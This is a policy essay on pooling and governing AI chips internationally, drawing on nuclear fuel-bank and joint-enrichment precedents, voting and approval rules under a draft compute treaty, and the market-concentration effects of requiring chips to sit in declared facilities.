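In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, *The Baruch Plan*, to the United Nations. It called for "managerial control or ownership" of potentially dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, as Smith (1946) reported in a telegram to Washington. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. According to the archive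 collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The authority was never created.

Countries that pooled their AI chips would face the same question of who goes first, since the United States would have far more to hand over than any other country.

### Fuel banks and joint plants

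Later proposals were more modest. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes the debate of the 2000s as largely a response to the risk that more countries would acquire sensitive nuclear plants. A group of experts reviewed the options, including supply guarantees and shared ownership, in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

A fuel bank guarantees supply. In the version the experts described, a country agrees not to build its own enrichment plant, and in return it can draw on a reserve if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The country has no say in how anyone else's plant runs. A jointly owned plant gives each partner a share of the output and sometimes a share of the control, but the partners may also learn how to enrich uranium themselves.

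| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Who can withhold supply | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 authority | The authority | Its own international staff | The authority, or a host that seized a plant | Never created |
| Urenco | British, Dutch and German shareholders | A joint company with plants in all three countries | Any of the three governments, for sales to other countries | In business since the 1970s |
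| Eurodif | France, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran | France | France | Enriched uranium from 1979 to 2012 |
| Angarsk center | Russia, with small stakes for Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine | Russia | Russia | Limited sales |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia | Russia | Russia or the IAEA | No known withdrawals |
| Kazakhstan fuel bank | The IAEA | A Kazakh company | The IAEA or Kazakhstan | No known withdrawals |

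Urenco comes closest to shared control. A committee of the three governments decides who may receive the technology, where major plants go and which customers are suitable, while managers run the business. Since 1993 the company has concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands, and centrifuge research in Germany. The IAEA experts thought this division could make it extremely difficult for one partner to break out alone. But they noted that a partner could leave on a year's notice and keep its existing plant running. The departing partner's main difficulty would be building new centrifuges.

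Joint ownership was hard to sustain even among these allies. The partners first planned to own every plant equally, wherever it stood. After disagreements over timing and marketing, they gave the host country two-thirds of a new plant, and later 90 percent. They then brought all the plants back under one owner.

Eurodif's partners bought a share of the output but had no access to the technology. The IAEA experts considered Eurodif the better model for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, since only France knew how the plant worked. But a partner could be denied its share of the output, as Iran was. Iran lent France $1 billion in the 1970s and acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent. After the 1979 revolution it stopped paying, then changed its mind and asked for uranium, which France refused to deliver. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received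 enriched uranium from the plant. It later cited the episode as a reason to build its own enrichment plant.

Russia set up the Angarsk center in Siberia in 2007 on similar lines, so its partners can buy enrichment but cannot learn how to do it. Ukraine took a 10 percent stake a few years before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The site also holds a reserve of about 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which Russia has promised to release at the IAEA's request.

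The Kazakhstan bank opened in 2019 with 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country can apply if a political dispute has interrupted its supply, it cannot buy fuel elsewhere, and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about its nuclear material. It does not have to give up the right to enrich uranium. The experts had described supplying fuel in exchange for such restraint, but the agency dropped that condition because many countries without enrichment plants objected to it. Earlier attempts in the 1970s and 1980s had failed mainly because governments could not agree on what recipients should promise.

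### A bank for computing time

A computing version of a fuel bank would guarantee computing access for countries that agreed not to keep large clusters. Suppose a country with no declared facility buys time on 10,000 H100-equivalents abroad for its hospitals and tax office. If the host government cut off the service in a trade dispute, the bank would check that the country had kept its promises and then move the work to chips in other countries, at about the market price.

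The bank could not store computing time as the Kazakhstan bank stores uranium, because an hour that a chip spends idle is lost. It would need working chips in reserve. If customers' work is spread evenly over *n* host countries and the bank must be able to replace any one of them, then:

spare capacity as a share of normal use = 1 ÷ (n − 1)

Twenty such countries would use 200,000 H100-equivalents in total. With five hosts, the bank would need 25 percent extra, or 50,000 chips, costing about $1.5 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. With ten hosts, it would need only about 22,000 extra. The bank could rent the spare chips to customers willing to stop at short notice, so most of the reserve would stay in use.

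A computing bank would also have to act much faster than a fuel bank. A reactor can usually run for a year or more between refuelings, so a fuel bank can take weeks to consider a request, but a hospital that loses access to its AI models is affected at once. The best rule would probably be to continue service automatically while the bank investigates. For that to work, the customer's software and encrypted data would already have to be at a second site.

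Computing is safer to supply than uranium in one respect. The IAEA experts noted that fuel for an ordinary power reactor has already had 60% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and the customer keeps it after a dispute. A computing customer keeps only the results and not the chips, though the results could include a trained model. The bank could limit this risk by letting customers run existing models but not train new ones.

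The same immediate cutoff makes the guarantee less convincing to customers. The IAEA experts warned that a fuel bank consisting only of suppliers' promises would leave the uranium in the countries its customers trusted least. The uranium market had several competing suppliers. One Finnish power plant, for example, had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years. A computing bank would have less choice, since a few American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and chips elsewhere could still need American export licenses. To be credible, the bank would need chips in several countries and advance permission from the United States to serve any member in good standing.

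### A jointly owned data center

A joint data center on the Eurodif model would be fairly easy to set up. Several countries would pay for the building and chips, the host's staff would run it, and each partner would receive computing time in proportion to its investment. But the host could still withhold a partner's computing time, as France withheld enriched uranium from Iran despite Iran's investment in Eurodif.

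Shared custody is harder to achieve, and two countries cannot do it on their own, because any approval rule would let either one block use of the chips or use them without the other's consent. With three partners, requiring approval from any two solves both problems, although two partners could then combine against the third. If all the chips are at one site, the host can always cut the power, so the partners would need sites in several countries to stop any one country from disabling all the chips.

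The partners could divide the work as Urenco does. One country might run the building, another the network, and a third might keep the cryptographic keys that authorize software. Technicians from two countries would carry out each repair together. Urenco's arrangement mainly restricts the construction of new capacity. With chips, that kind of restriction would take effect too slowly, as would withholding spare parts, so the partners would have to divide a task that the chips depend on every day.

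Staff from different countries can watch one another, but they can also steal. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which based its enrichment program on them. In a data center, a technician could copy a valuable model or attach a device that altered the chips' behavior. The partners could reduce these risks by keeping models encrypted and having staff work in pairs, but each country would probably still worry most about its rival's technicians.

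A joint data center would also need far more frequent investment than an enrichment plant. Uranium can be stored for decades, and Eurodif ran the same plant for 33 years. But the world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that partners who held a tenth of it at the start of 2026 would probably hold less than 4 percent by the end of the year unless they kept buying.

Some partners would be unable or unwilling to keep paying. Italy took 23 percent of Eurodif's output, then built fewer reactors than it had planned and could not use the uranium it had to buy. France's share grew as its partners withdrew. Ownership of a joint data center could shift in the same way, until one country owned most of the chips and the others had little influence. A treaty that limited chip production would slow this shift by keeping existing chips useful for longer.

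### Three proposals for pooled computing

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, training runs above a set size would be illegal. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the MIRI draft's ban. The facility would work on safer designs before attempting more capable ones, and would stop if it could not show they were safe. Members would share the benefits, which would probably start with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

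The consortium's "compute bank" appears only in a footnote to the proposal, as something that "some versions" might include. It would let people use the facility's computing power remotely while staff monitored what they did. It is more like a shared research computer than a fuel bank, because it does not guarantee supply to a country that loses access elsewhere.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. They acknowledge that one center might progress more slowly than many competing groups, and that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could be an alternative. They also acknowledge that admitting staff from every member country could weaken security. They do not discuss whether governments would accept the plan. MIRI's researchers reject such joint projects on safety grounds.

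The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more recent proposal, would pool much more of the world's computing power. An international body would bring most of the chips used for frontier training and inference into a few sites, starting with the largest existing sites. It would develop AI models there, and member states would run them on the body's chips for approved purposes. As trust grew, states would regain control of more computing power, under quotas that took population and need into account.

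The argument for pooling the chips is that inspection alone would leave countries competing to automate their economies and armies, while pooling would remove that pressure. The proposal models its quick decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952. That body had real power over the coal and steel industries of recent enemies, but it did not own their mines and mills or move them into shared sites, so it is a better precedent for joint regulation than for joint custody.

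The strategy would restrain a host country without relying on the body's authority. A large enough minority of members could switch off the chips remotely, and as a last resort a state could attack a site with missiles, which is why the sites would be far from cities. Until the off-switches are ready, deterrence would depend mostly on the threat of missile attack.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool chips, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. It argues that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than there are member countries. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and receive access in proportion.

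The blueprint puts the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. These figures cover only known clusters and total about 7 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for the world at the end of 2025, so the proportions are uncertain. By the usual conversion, 79,000 chips working together would need about 73 days for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and three and a half hours to break the training ban in the MIRI draft.

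Abecassis and colleagues also counted on five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. In November 2026 the European Commission's president spoke of seven, according to Xinhua. The partners would have to keep spending heavily. The blueprint projects that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. A partner with a 10 percent share would pay $300 million for the 2025 hardware and about $2 billion for the 2028 hardware. Some forecasts the blueprint cites are many times higher.

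Without a treaty, this partnership would add another competitor at the frontier without restraining the existing ones. It could still make later inspections easier, since its chips would be in a few sites with shared records. The reasoning behind the proposal also suggests that it would be hard to persuade countries to rely on a computing bank. Abecassis and colleagues advise members to avoid computers in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because a provider could cut off access, steal data or tamper with models. They think better hardware security might eventually change that advice. Until then, many of the countries a bank would most need to attract may prefer to own a share of the chips.

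### Can part-owners overrule the host?

There is no clear example of joint ownership stopping a host government determined to take control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) concedes that its proposed international authority could not defend its plants against the country around them, and that any UN guard would be little more than a token. The IAEA experts also warned that a host could expel the foreign staff and run a joint plant alone.

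Urenco has lasted half a century without any partner seizing it, but the partners are close allies and none is known to have tried. Cases outside the nuclear industry are better tests. In 1956 Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company, whose main owners were the British government and French investors. Britain and France invaded together with Israel, then withdrew under American pressure. Egypt kept the canal and later compensated the shareholders.

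At Kaesong, an industrial park in North Korea, South Korean companies owned the factories and South Korea supplied the electricity. When South Korea suspended the project in 2016, the North expelled the South Korean staff and froze the companies' assets, and the South cut the power. The designers of a joint data center would want a similar arrangement, in which the owners control something the site needs every day. Cutting the power worked only for a time, and South Korea later accused the North of running some of the factories without permission. A large data center would be harder to restart because it needs so much power, but a host with a strong grid could reconnect it.

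Joint ownership can still discourage a seizure, because seizing the chips would anger several governments at once and the foreign staff could raise the alarm. The IAEA experts suggested that hosts could promise in advance to return equipment and let inspections continue if they left the agreement. Those promises would give the other owners a clear legal claim and perhaps make them quicker to respond, though a host prepared to break a treaty might break the promises too.

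The 1946 committee instead wanted to balance the authority's plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. It estimated that the country that seized them would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. A host that seized a large data center might need only about two months for a major training run, so the others would have much less time to respond. Balance also protects countries only against falling behind a rival. It would not stop one of them from training a model nobody can control, and having chips of their own might tempt the other governments to start a run too.

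## Who would approve workloads on jointly held computers?

Countries that share a data center have to decide which jobs their agreement allows, and who gets machine time when the allowed jobs need more chips than are free. Suppose a team wants to train a medical model of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about 35 days. Someone has to judge whether the agreement permits the model. If it does, someone has to decide whether the team should get the chips before a climate laboratory does.

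If one committee made both decisions, a member could quietly block a rival's job by claiming that the machine was full. Separate bodies would make that harder. EUROfusion, Europe's fusion research consortium, has a related arrangement, with one committee setting the policy on access and priorities and another allocating the computing time.

### Published tests or case-by-case approval?

The partners could publish a list of tests and approve every job that passes. The tests might cover the size of a training run, its methods and the applicant's identity. Officials would only have to check facts, so applicants could predict the decision and outsiders could tell when an official had made a mistake. Officials who judged each job on its merits would have much more power. They could refuse one company and approve its competitor without breaking any rule, or trade approvals for favors.

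However, published tests would miss some dangerous jobs. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits the amount of computation instead. A new training method could produce a dangerous model using much less computation than the limit allows, and a developer could split a large project into several runs that each stay under the limit.

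The size of a run doesn't reveal its purpose, either. In 2022, as an experiment, a drug-discovery company changed its model to favor toxic molecules instead of non-toxic ones. In under six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that might be lethal, including a known nerve agent.

Officials therefore need some room for judgment. A reasonable compromise would be to admit jobs that pass published tests, but let an official suspend a job for a short, fixed time if the official gives written reasons.

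### The rules in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft governs chips that countries and companies hold separately, so it lets the owners decide how to allocate machine time. It is still a useful model for a joint facility because it specifies who has to approve a training run. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector. The developer's government must also report these runs beforehand, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Larger runs are banned unless the Coalition Technical Body exempts them.

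Officials have little discretion over small runs but a great deal over medium-sized ones, where either inspector can refuse or demand changes. The draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, set a deadline or require an explanation, although negotiators could add all three in the annexes it leaves for later.

Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest two thresholds, but they would leave training runs that fall between the two to the regulator of the country where the training takes place. This avoids a foreign veto, but it would satisfy a rival only if the rival trusted that regulator, and the two inspectors are meant to solve that problem of trust.

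### A medical model, step by step

The medical model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, falls in the middle band only if the team trains it from scratch. If the team instead adapted a model that predates the agreement, the same amount of computing would be three times the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Most medical developers would probably prefer to adapt an existing model, so the limit could affect many of them.

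If the team does start from scratch, several parties can stop it:

| Step | Who can block the run alone |
|---|---|
| The team's government reports the run, with all code and data and an estimate of its size | That government, by not reporting it |
| The Technical Body checks that it has enough access to the data | The Technical Body |
| Inspectors check that every technique is on the approved list | The Technical Body, the United States or China, if a technique still has to be added |
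| The American inspector signs | The United States |
| The Chinese inspector signs | China |
| The Technical Body monitors the training | The Technical Body, by ordering a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior |
| The Technical Body's director lowers the training limit in an emergency | The director, for 30 days |

A Brazilian team would therefore need the cooperation of its own government, the United States, China and the Technical Body, while an American team would need only the last three.

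The emergency power could interrupt a run that everyone had already approved. If the director lowered the ban to 10²³ FLOP on the tenth day of training, the team would have to stop. Either the United States or China could end the change after 30 days by withholding approval. The team would then have 25 days of training left, and might need the Technical Body's permission to resume. The draft does not say whether the director could reissue the order.

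The exemption for medical technology may help less than it seems to. It would let the Technical Body presume that a medium-sized medical run should go ahead, but the draft doesn't say whether the two inspectors would still have to sign. If they would, the exemption would remove only one obstacle. Either country could also veto the exemption itself.

The same veto could weaken the safety checks, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. Read literally, the draft would let the United States or China cancel a pause on a run from its own country. Negotiators should probably exclude pauses from the veto, at least for a few weeks.

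### How scientists share expensive machines

EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union and some 30 countries, has allocated supercomputer time since 2021. It owns machines outright or together with the countries that host them. It manages 35 to 50 percent of a machine's time, depending on the type of machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The other funders control the rest. Applicants can choose among several routes for work ranging from small tests to very large projects, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

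One EuroHPC JU access route for AI projects comes close to a published test. According to EuroHPC JU (2024), reviewers score each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria. A proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 in total. Proposals that pass get computing time in order of arrival until it runs out. According to EuroHPC JU slides, two reviewers assess each proposal without a panel meeting, and the target is about a month from application to allocation.

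Where computing time is scarcer, reviewers can rank the proposals instead. A committee of scientists and engineers does this for EuroHPC JU, so a good project can lose to better ones. Ranking probably uses the machine better, but it gives the reviewers more power and may favor established laboratories. Taking proposals in order of arrival favors the applicants who can write them fastest.

EuroHPC also limits the share of computing time that some users can get. Its governing board can grant only a small percentage without an open call (EuroHPC JU, 2021). Discoverer (2024), the access policy of a EuroHPC machine in Bulgaria, caps commercial use at 20 percent. A joint AI facility could copy these limits, since a cap on discretionary grants restrains favoritism even if nobody can prove it in a particular case.

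CERN keeps its member governments further from individual decisions. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, which sets policy and budgets. Physicists propose experiments to expert committees, and a research board led by the director-general decides which go ahead. For the largest experiments, a separate group of experts reviews computing requests before the funding agencies consider them.

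Reviewers at both institutions mainly judge whether a project is good science, so their procedures are a good guide to sharing machine time but help little in deciding which AI models are too dangerous to train. Governments can leave CERN's choices to physicists partly because a bad choice wastes money but doesn't threaten anyone's security.

### Unanimity, majority and weighted votes

Unanimity protects each member from the others, but it works badly in a large group. If each member refused 5 percent of harmless jobs for unrelated political reasons, independently of the others, the share blocked under unanimity would be:

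1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of members

If every member had to approve each job, and each independently refused 5 percent of harmless jobs, two members would block about 10 percent of harmless jobs and nine would block 37 percent. Under simple majority voting, nine members would block only about one harmless job in 30,000. Real refusals would not be independent, because allies tend to vote together, so a majority could block every job from a country it disliked.

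Countries could instead vote in proportion to their share of the chips. Since American companies hold more than 70 percent of the capacity, the United States could decide everything alone by simple majority. If decisions needed 75 percent, it would need only a small partner to pass them and could still block any decision alone. China has about a tenth of the capacity, which is too little to block a decision on its own under either rule.

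EuroHPC's governing board avoids this by giving the European Union, its largest member, a veto but not control. Under the EU regulation that created the current partnership, the EU has half the votes and the participating countries share the other half equally when the board sets the conditions for access. A decision needs the EU's vote and at least half of the countries' votes. For buying or transferring a particular machine, the countries' votes are weighted by their contributions, and a decision needs 75 percent of the total vote. A country that made more than half of the countries' combined contribution could block the decision alone.

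One plan for pooling chips draws on the European Coal and Steel Community, which linked France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. Its High Authority had nine members, who were independent of their governments and decided by majority. For some major decisions, they needed the assent of a council of ministers, one from each country. Assent normally required a majority of the ministers, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the community's coal and steel, which in practice meant France or West Germany. The other members could not approve a decision that both of these countries opposed, but neither country could block one alone.

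| Voting rule | Risk of deadlock | Risk of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | High, and rises with each new member | Low, though any member can demand favors for its consent |
| Simple majority, one vote each | Low | A stable bloc can outvote the rest every time |
| Votes in proportion to chips | Low | The United States decides alone |
| EuroHPC's access rules | Moderate | The largest member can block but can't decide alone |
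| Coal and steel ministers | Moderate | One large member and its allies can overrule the other |

The coal and steel rule would be hard to apply to AI. If a majority had to include either the United States or China, the United States could approve its own training runs with its allies' votes. China would hardly accept that, so decisions on what is safe to train will probably need the consent of both countries. That is a good reason to settle most cases with published tests, so that the two have fewer decisions to make.

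Machine time doesn't need the same protection, because a deadlock would simply leave expensive chips idle. Under the coal and steel treaty, the ministers had to agree unanimously on how to share out supplies in a serious shortage. If they couldn't, the High Authority divided the supplies among the countries according to consumption and exports. The partners in a data center could likewise agree on fixed shares of machine time that apply whenever they can't agree on another division.

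Formal powers may still fail if governments don't support them. In 1959, during a coal glut, the ministers refused the High Authority's request to impose emergency production limits.

### Military jobs, chatbots and emergencies

Military work is the hardest to fit into a joint approval system. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, but its approval rules make no exception for classified training. If the US Navy wanted to train a model of 5 × 10²² FLOP, a Chinese inspector would have to check the code and sign. The Navy would presumably stay below 10²² FLOP, use existing models or seek an exemption, which China could veto.

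CERN's founding convention rules out work for military requirements. EuroHPC focuses on civilian uses, but the European Union can request direct access for work it considers essential to its security and defense. Allies can tolerate such an exception, but it would be safer to exclude military jobs from a machine that rivals share and let each country run them on its own declared chips, under the same training limits. Reviewers would still face hard cases, since software that finds boats in distress can also find military targets. Excluding military work would also give governments a reason to keep their best chips out of the shared facility.

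Inference raises a different problem because it can continue indefinitely. A chatbot service that kept 10,000 H100s fully busy for a year would use about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times the level above which the draft bans training. It would need no prior approval, because the thresholds apply only to training. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, the rules would have to cover inference too, and would become more invasive.

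Nobody could approve millions of queries one at a time, so the partners could instead license the service for a named model, a maximum number of chips and a fixed period, and make its provider responsible for screening users. They would also need to reserve capacity for the service, since a hospital can't stop using its AI model when a research grant ends. EuroHPC's AI projects receive a fixed amount of computing time over 12 months, which suits research better than a permanent service. Europe may need different rules soon, because an amendment reproduced by EU Monitor defines "AI gigafactories" as sites that handle large-scale inference as well as training.

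In an emergency, approval could take much longer than the computing. If a center with 100,000 H100s reserved 5 percent of its capacity for urgent work, those 5,000 chips could train the medical model in about 17 hours. EuroHPC's fast route for AI takes a month, but the European Union can ask for immediate access for health emergencies and crisis management. The MIRI draft has no fast route for an urgent training run, though the Technical Body's director could try to use the medical exemption.

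A joint center could let its director start an urgent job that passes the safety tests, and require the partners to confirm the decision within a few days. This works well for allocating machine time, since the partners can compensate whoever had to wait. It is riskier for waiving a safety limit on training, because the run might finish before anyone could object. The director should therefore be able to reorder the queue without prior approval, but not waive a safety limit.

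### Appeals and countries without a vote

If an inspector refuses a team's run, the team has almost no remedy under the MIRI draft. Only governments can raise a dispute, so the team must first persuade its own government to raise one. That government can complain to the other country and then to the Executive Council, but the Council acts only by consensus. If a Chinese inspector refused the run, China could block a ruling in the team's favor, and the United States could do the same if the inspector were American. The refusal might not count as a violation anyway, since the draft lets inspectors withhold consent.

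The coal and steel treaty gave companies more protection. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions, and a company could challenge a decision addressed to it in an independent court. EuroHPC's agreements with its hosts also give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction, but only over disputes with the host, not complaints from rejected applicants.

Written reasons would be most useful if the tests were published, because a court could then check whether the job had passed them. Some reasons would have to stay partly secret, since fully explaining why a training method is dangerous could teach others to use it. The approving body could publish which test the job failed and give the technical details only to the applicant and a small appeal panel. The panel would need a deadline of days or weeks, because chips lose value quickly and a long delay can be as damaging as a refusal.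 A job that had failed a safety test should not run while its appeal was pending.

Most countries would have no vote. MIRI's *Summary* describes the Executive Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Those two could amend the agreement for everyone. Other members could suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years, and join the Council's discussions if invited. EuroHPC's observer countries also have no vote, but their position is somewhat better because each can normally send a delegate who receives the documents and takes part in debates.

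A country in that position has little protection if the rules change to its disadvantage. If the Council halved the threshold for approval, a Brazilian university would have to comply, and Brazil could avoid the change only by leaving the agreement and giving up its large clusters. A joint facility could offer such countries a guaranteed share of machine time, a right to written reasons for decisions and access to the appeal panel, which would probably be worth more to them than one vote among many.

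## Would mandatory consolidation strengthen the largest data-center operators?

The MIRI draft leaves chips in private ownership, so a university that had to move its chips out of its own building would probably rent space from a company. That company could easily be one of the few technology firms that own most of the world's AI chips, and it might sell AI services that compete with its tenants' work. The rule is meant to restrain AI development, but it could give the biggest developers captive customers.

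### Who owns, hosts and sells AI computing

Owning AI chips, running the data centers that house them and selling computing power are separate businesses, although some of the same companies lead in each.

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

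Some of the heaviest users of AI chips own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented.

There is much less data on hosting. Oracle leases most of its data centers, so it owns chips in other companies' buildings. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again. In July 2026, Epoch's list of very large sites had more than 60 entries, some still under construction. The sites totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents, equal to 27 percent of the capacity in use worldwide, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026).

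*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share of world cloud sales in the third quarter of 2026 at 26 percent, Microsoft's at 19 percent and Google's at 16 percent. No other company had more than 4 percent. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, including ordinary websites and databases, so they are a poor guide to AI computing. Meta, one of the largest owners of AI chips, is missing from the ranking because it has no cloud business. Anthropic has 2 percent of sales but owns very few AI chips.

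The largest firms are also spending on a scale few others could match. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Only part of this buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion.

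### What a 16-chip limit would cost four owners

A university with 40 H100s, a start-up with 400, a regional cloud company with 5,000 and a very large operator with 100,000 would all be above the limit, so all four would need a declared facility.

Suppose that turning a site into a declared facility and keeping it open to inspectors costs $500,000 a year, whatever its size. The figure is invented, but it shows how a fixed cost falls on different owners:

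| Owner | H100s | Fixed cost per chip each year | What the MIRI draft would probably mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 40 | $12,500 | Chips move to a larger site |
| Start-up | 400 | $1,250 | Chips move to a larger site |
| Regional cloud company | 5,000 | $100 | Unclear, because the draft has no general rule for this size |
| Very large operator | 100,000 | $5 | Chips stay |

The real gap would be narrower, since a large hall needs more cameras and probably resident inspectors. Nobody has measured these costs, because no such inspections exist yet. The closest evidence comes from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. The CMA found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs than smaller ones, and that entering the business takes heavy investment that a company mostly cannot recover if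 it leaves.

The university could instead pay a host to house its chips. If the host charged $250 a month per kilowatt, another invented figure, 40 H100s drawing 52 kilowatts would cost $156,000 a year, or $3,900 per chip. Part of that would replace what the university already pays for electricity and cooling. Compliance alone would cost more than three times as much per chip in a declared basement, so the university would probably move its chips even if the law let them stay.

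The start-up would pay about $1.56 million a year at the same rate, but its bigger worry may be who the host is. Some companies buy their own chips to get more control or to keep their data private, according to Epoch AI. The host's technicians would handle the start-up's hardware, and the host could see from the power meter when the start-up was training a model. If the host sold a competing model, it would have a motive to delay the start-up's repairs, and the start-up might find that hard to prove.

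The outcome for the regional cloud company depends on whether it can stay in its own building. If it has to move, it becomes a tenant of a competitor and can no longer promise local customers that their data stay in a building it controls. If it stays and its building qualifies, it could gain business by hosting the university and the start-up.

Very large operators would keep their sites and may gain tenants, but they also have the most to lose from the rest of the treaty, because the draft bans the large training runs that account for much of the demand for their chips.

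That ban could also affect hosting fees. Capacity is scarce now. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply. An owner with 120 days to find space in such a market would have little bargaining power. If the treaty stopped the largest training runs, operators might have spare room and compete for tenants. Fees would probably be highest in the first months, when everyone had to move at once.

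### A worked example

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A market with a single company scores 10,000, and one with many small companies scores close to zero.

Suppose four operators host 30, 25, 20 and 15 percent of a country's AI chips, and ten others host 1 percent each. The index is:

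30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + (10 × 1²) = 2,160

If the ten must all move their chips to the largest operator, that operator hosts 40 percent:

40² + 25² + 20² + 15² = 2,850

Ownership concentration does not change, because the ten owners keep their chips. Hosting concentration still rises by 690 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is a large increase. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

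The result depends heavily on where the ten go:

| Destination of the ten small operators' chips | Index for hosting |
|---|---|
| They stay where they are | 2,160 |
| One new site, independent of the four | 2,250 |
| Divided equally among the four | 2,625 |
| All to the largest operator | 2,850 |

A higher index doesn't prove that prices would rise. The largest operator might have lower costs and pass some of the savings on, particularly if the other three had empty halls and wanted the ten as tenants. Prices would also depend on how long the tenants' contracts last and how easily they could leave.

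The index could also understate the problem, because the four large operators fill most of their space with their own chips, which they would never put up for rent. If the ten are the only tenants and the largest operator hosts them all, that operator has the whole rental business, and the index for that business alone is 10,000.

The index also cannot show whether a host would refuse tenants. An operator with 40 percent of hosting and no AI products of its own has little reason to refuse one, while an operator with 15 percent might refuse a start-up whose model competes with the operator's.

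The example fits a small country better than the world. One percent of the capacity in use worldwide in July 2026 was about 440,000 H100-equivalents, far above the 10,000 beyond which the MIRI draft expects a data center to stay in place. In a country with 50,000 chips, 1 percent is 500, and a cluster of that size would have to move. Worldwide, the index would probably change very little, because small owners hold a small share of the chips. Any harm would fall on those owners and on countries with few places to host chips.

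### Is this just cloud computing?

Scher and colleagues point out that cloud customers already use data centers remotely. Even leading AI developers rent from competitors. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data center, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*.

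But Anthropic chose to rent, and a customer that pays $15 billion a year can negotiate. The university would have neither the choice nor the bargaining power. Today, a cloud company that raises its prices too far risks losing customers who buy their own machines instead. The rule would weaken that restraint on prices, since anyone with more than 16 H100s would still need space in a declared facility.

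In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in ordinary cloud computing was also not working well in Britain. Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, and for years both had earned returns well above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year, partly because providers charge fees for moving data out. These fees weigh most heavily on smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. The CMA did not estimate how much customers were overpaying, but it calculated that prices 5 percent too high would cost British customers about £500 million a year.

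Switching could be even harder for the owner of hosted chips. A cloud customer only has to move data and software, whereas the university would have to move its servers, after giving two weeks' notice and getting the Technical Body's approval. Its chips would be out of use during the move.

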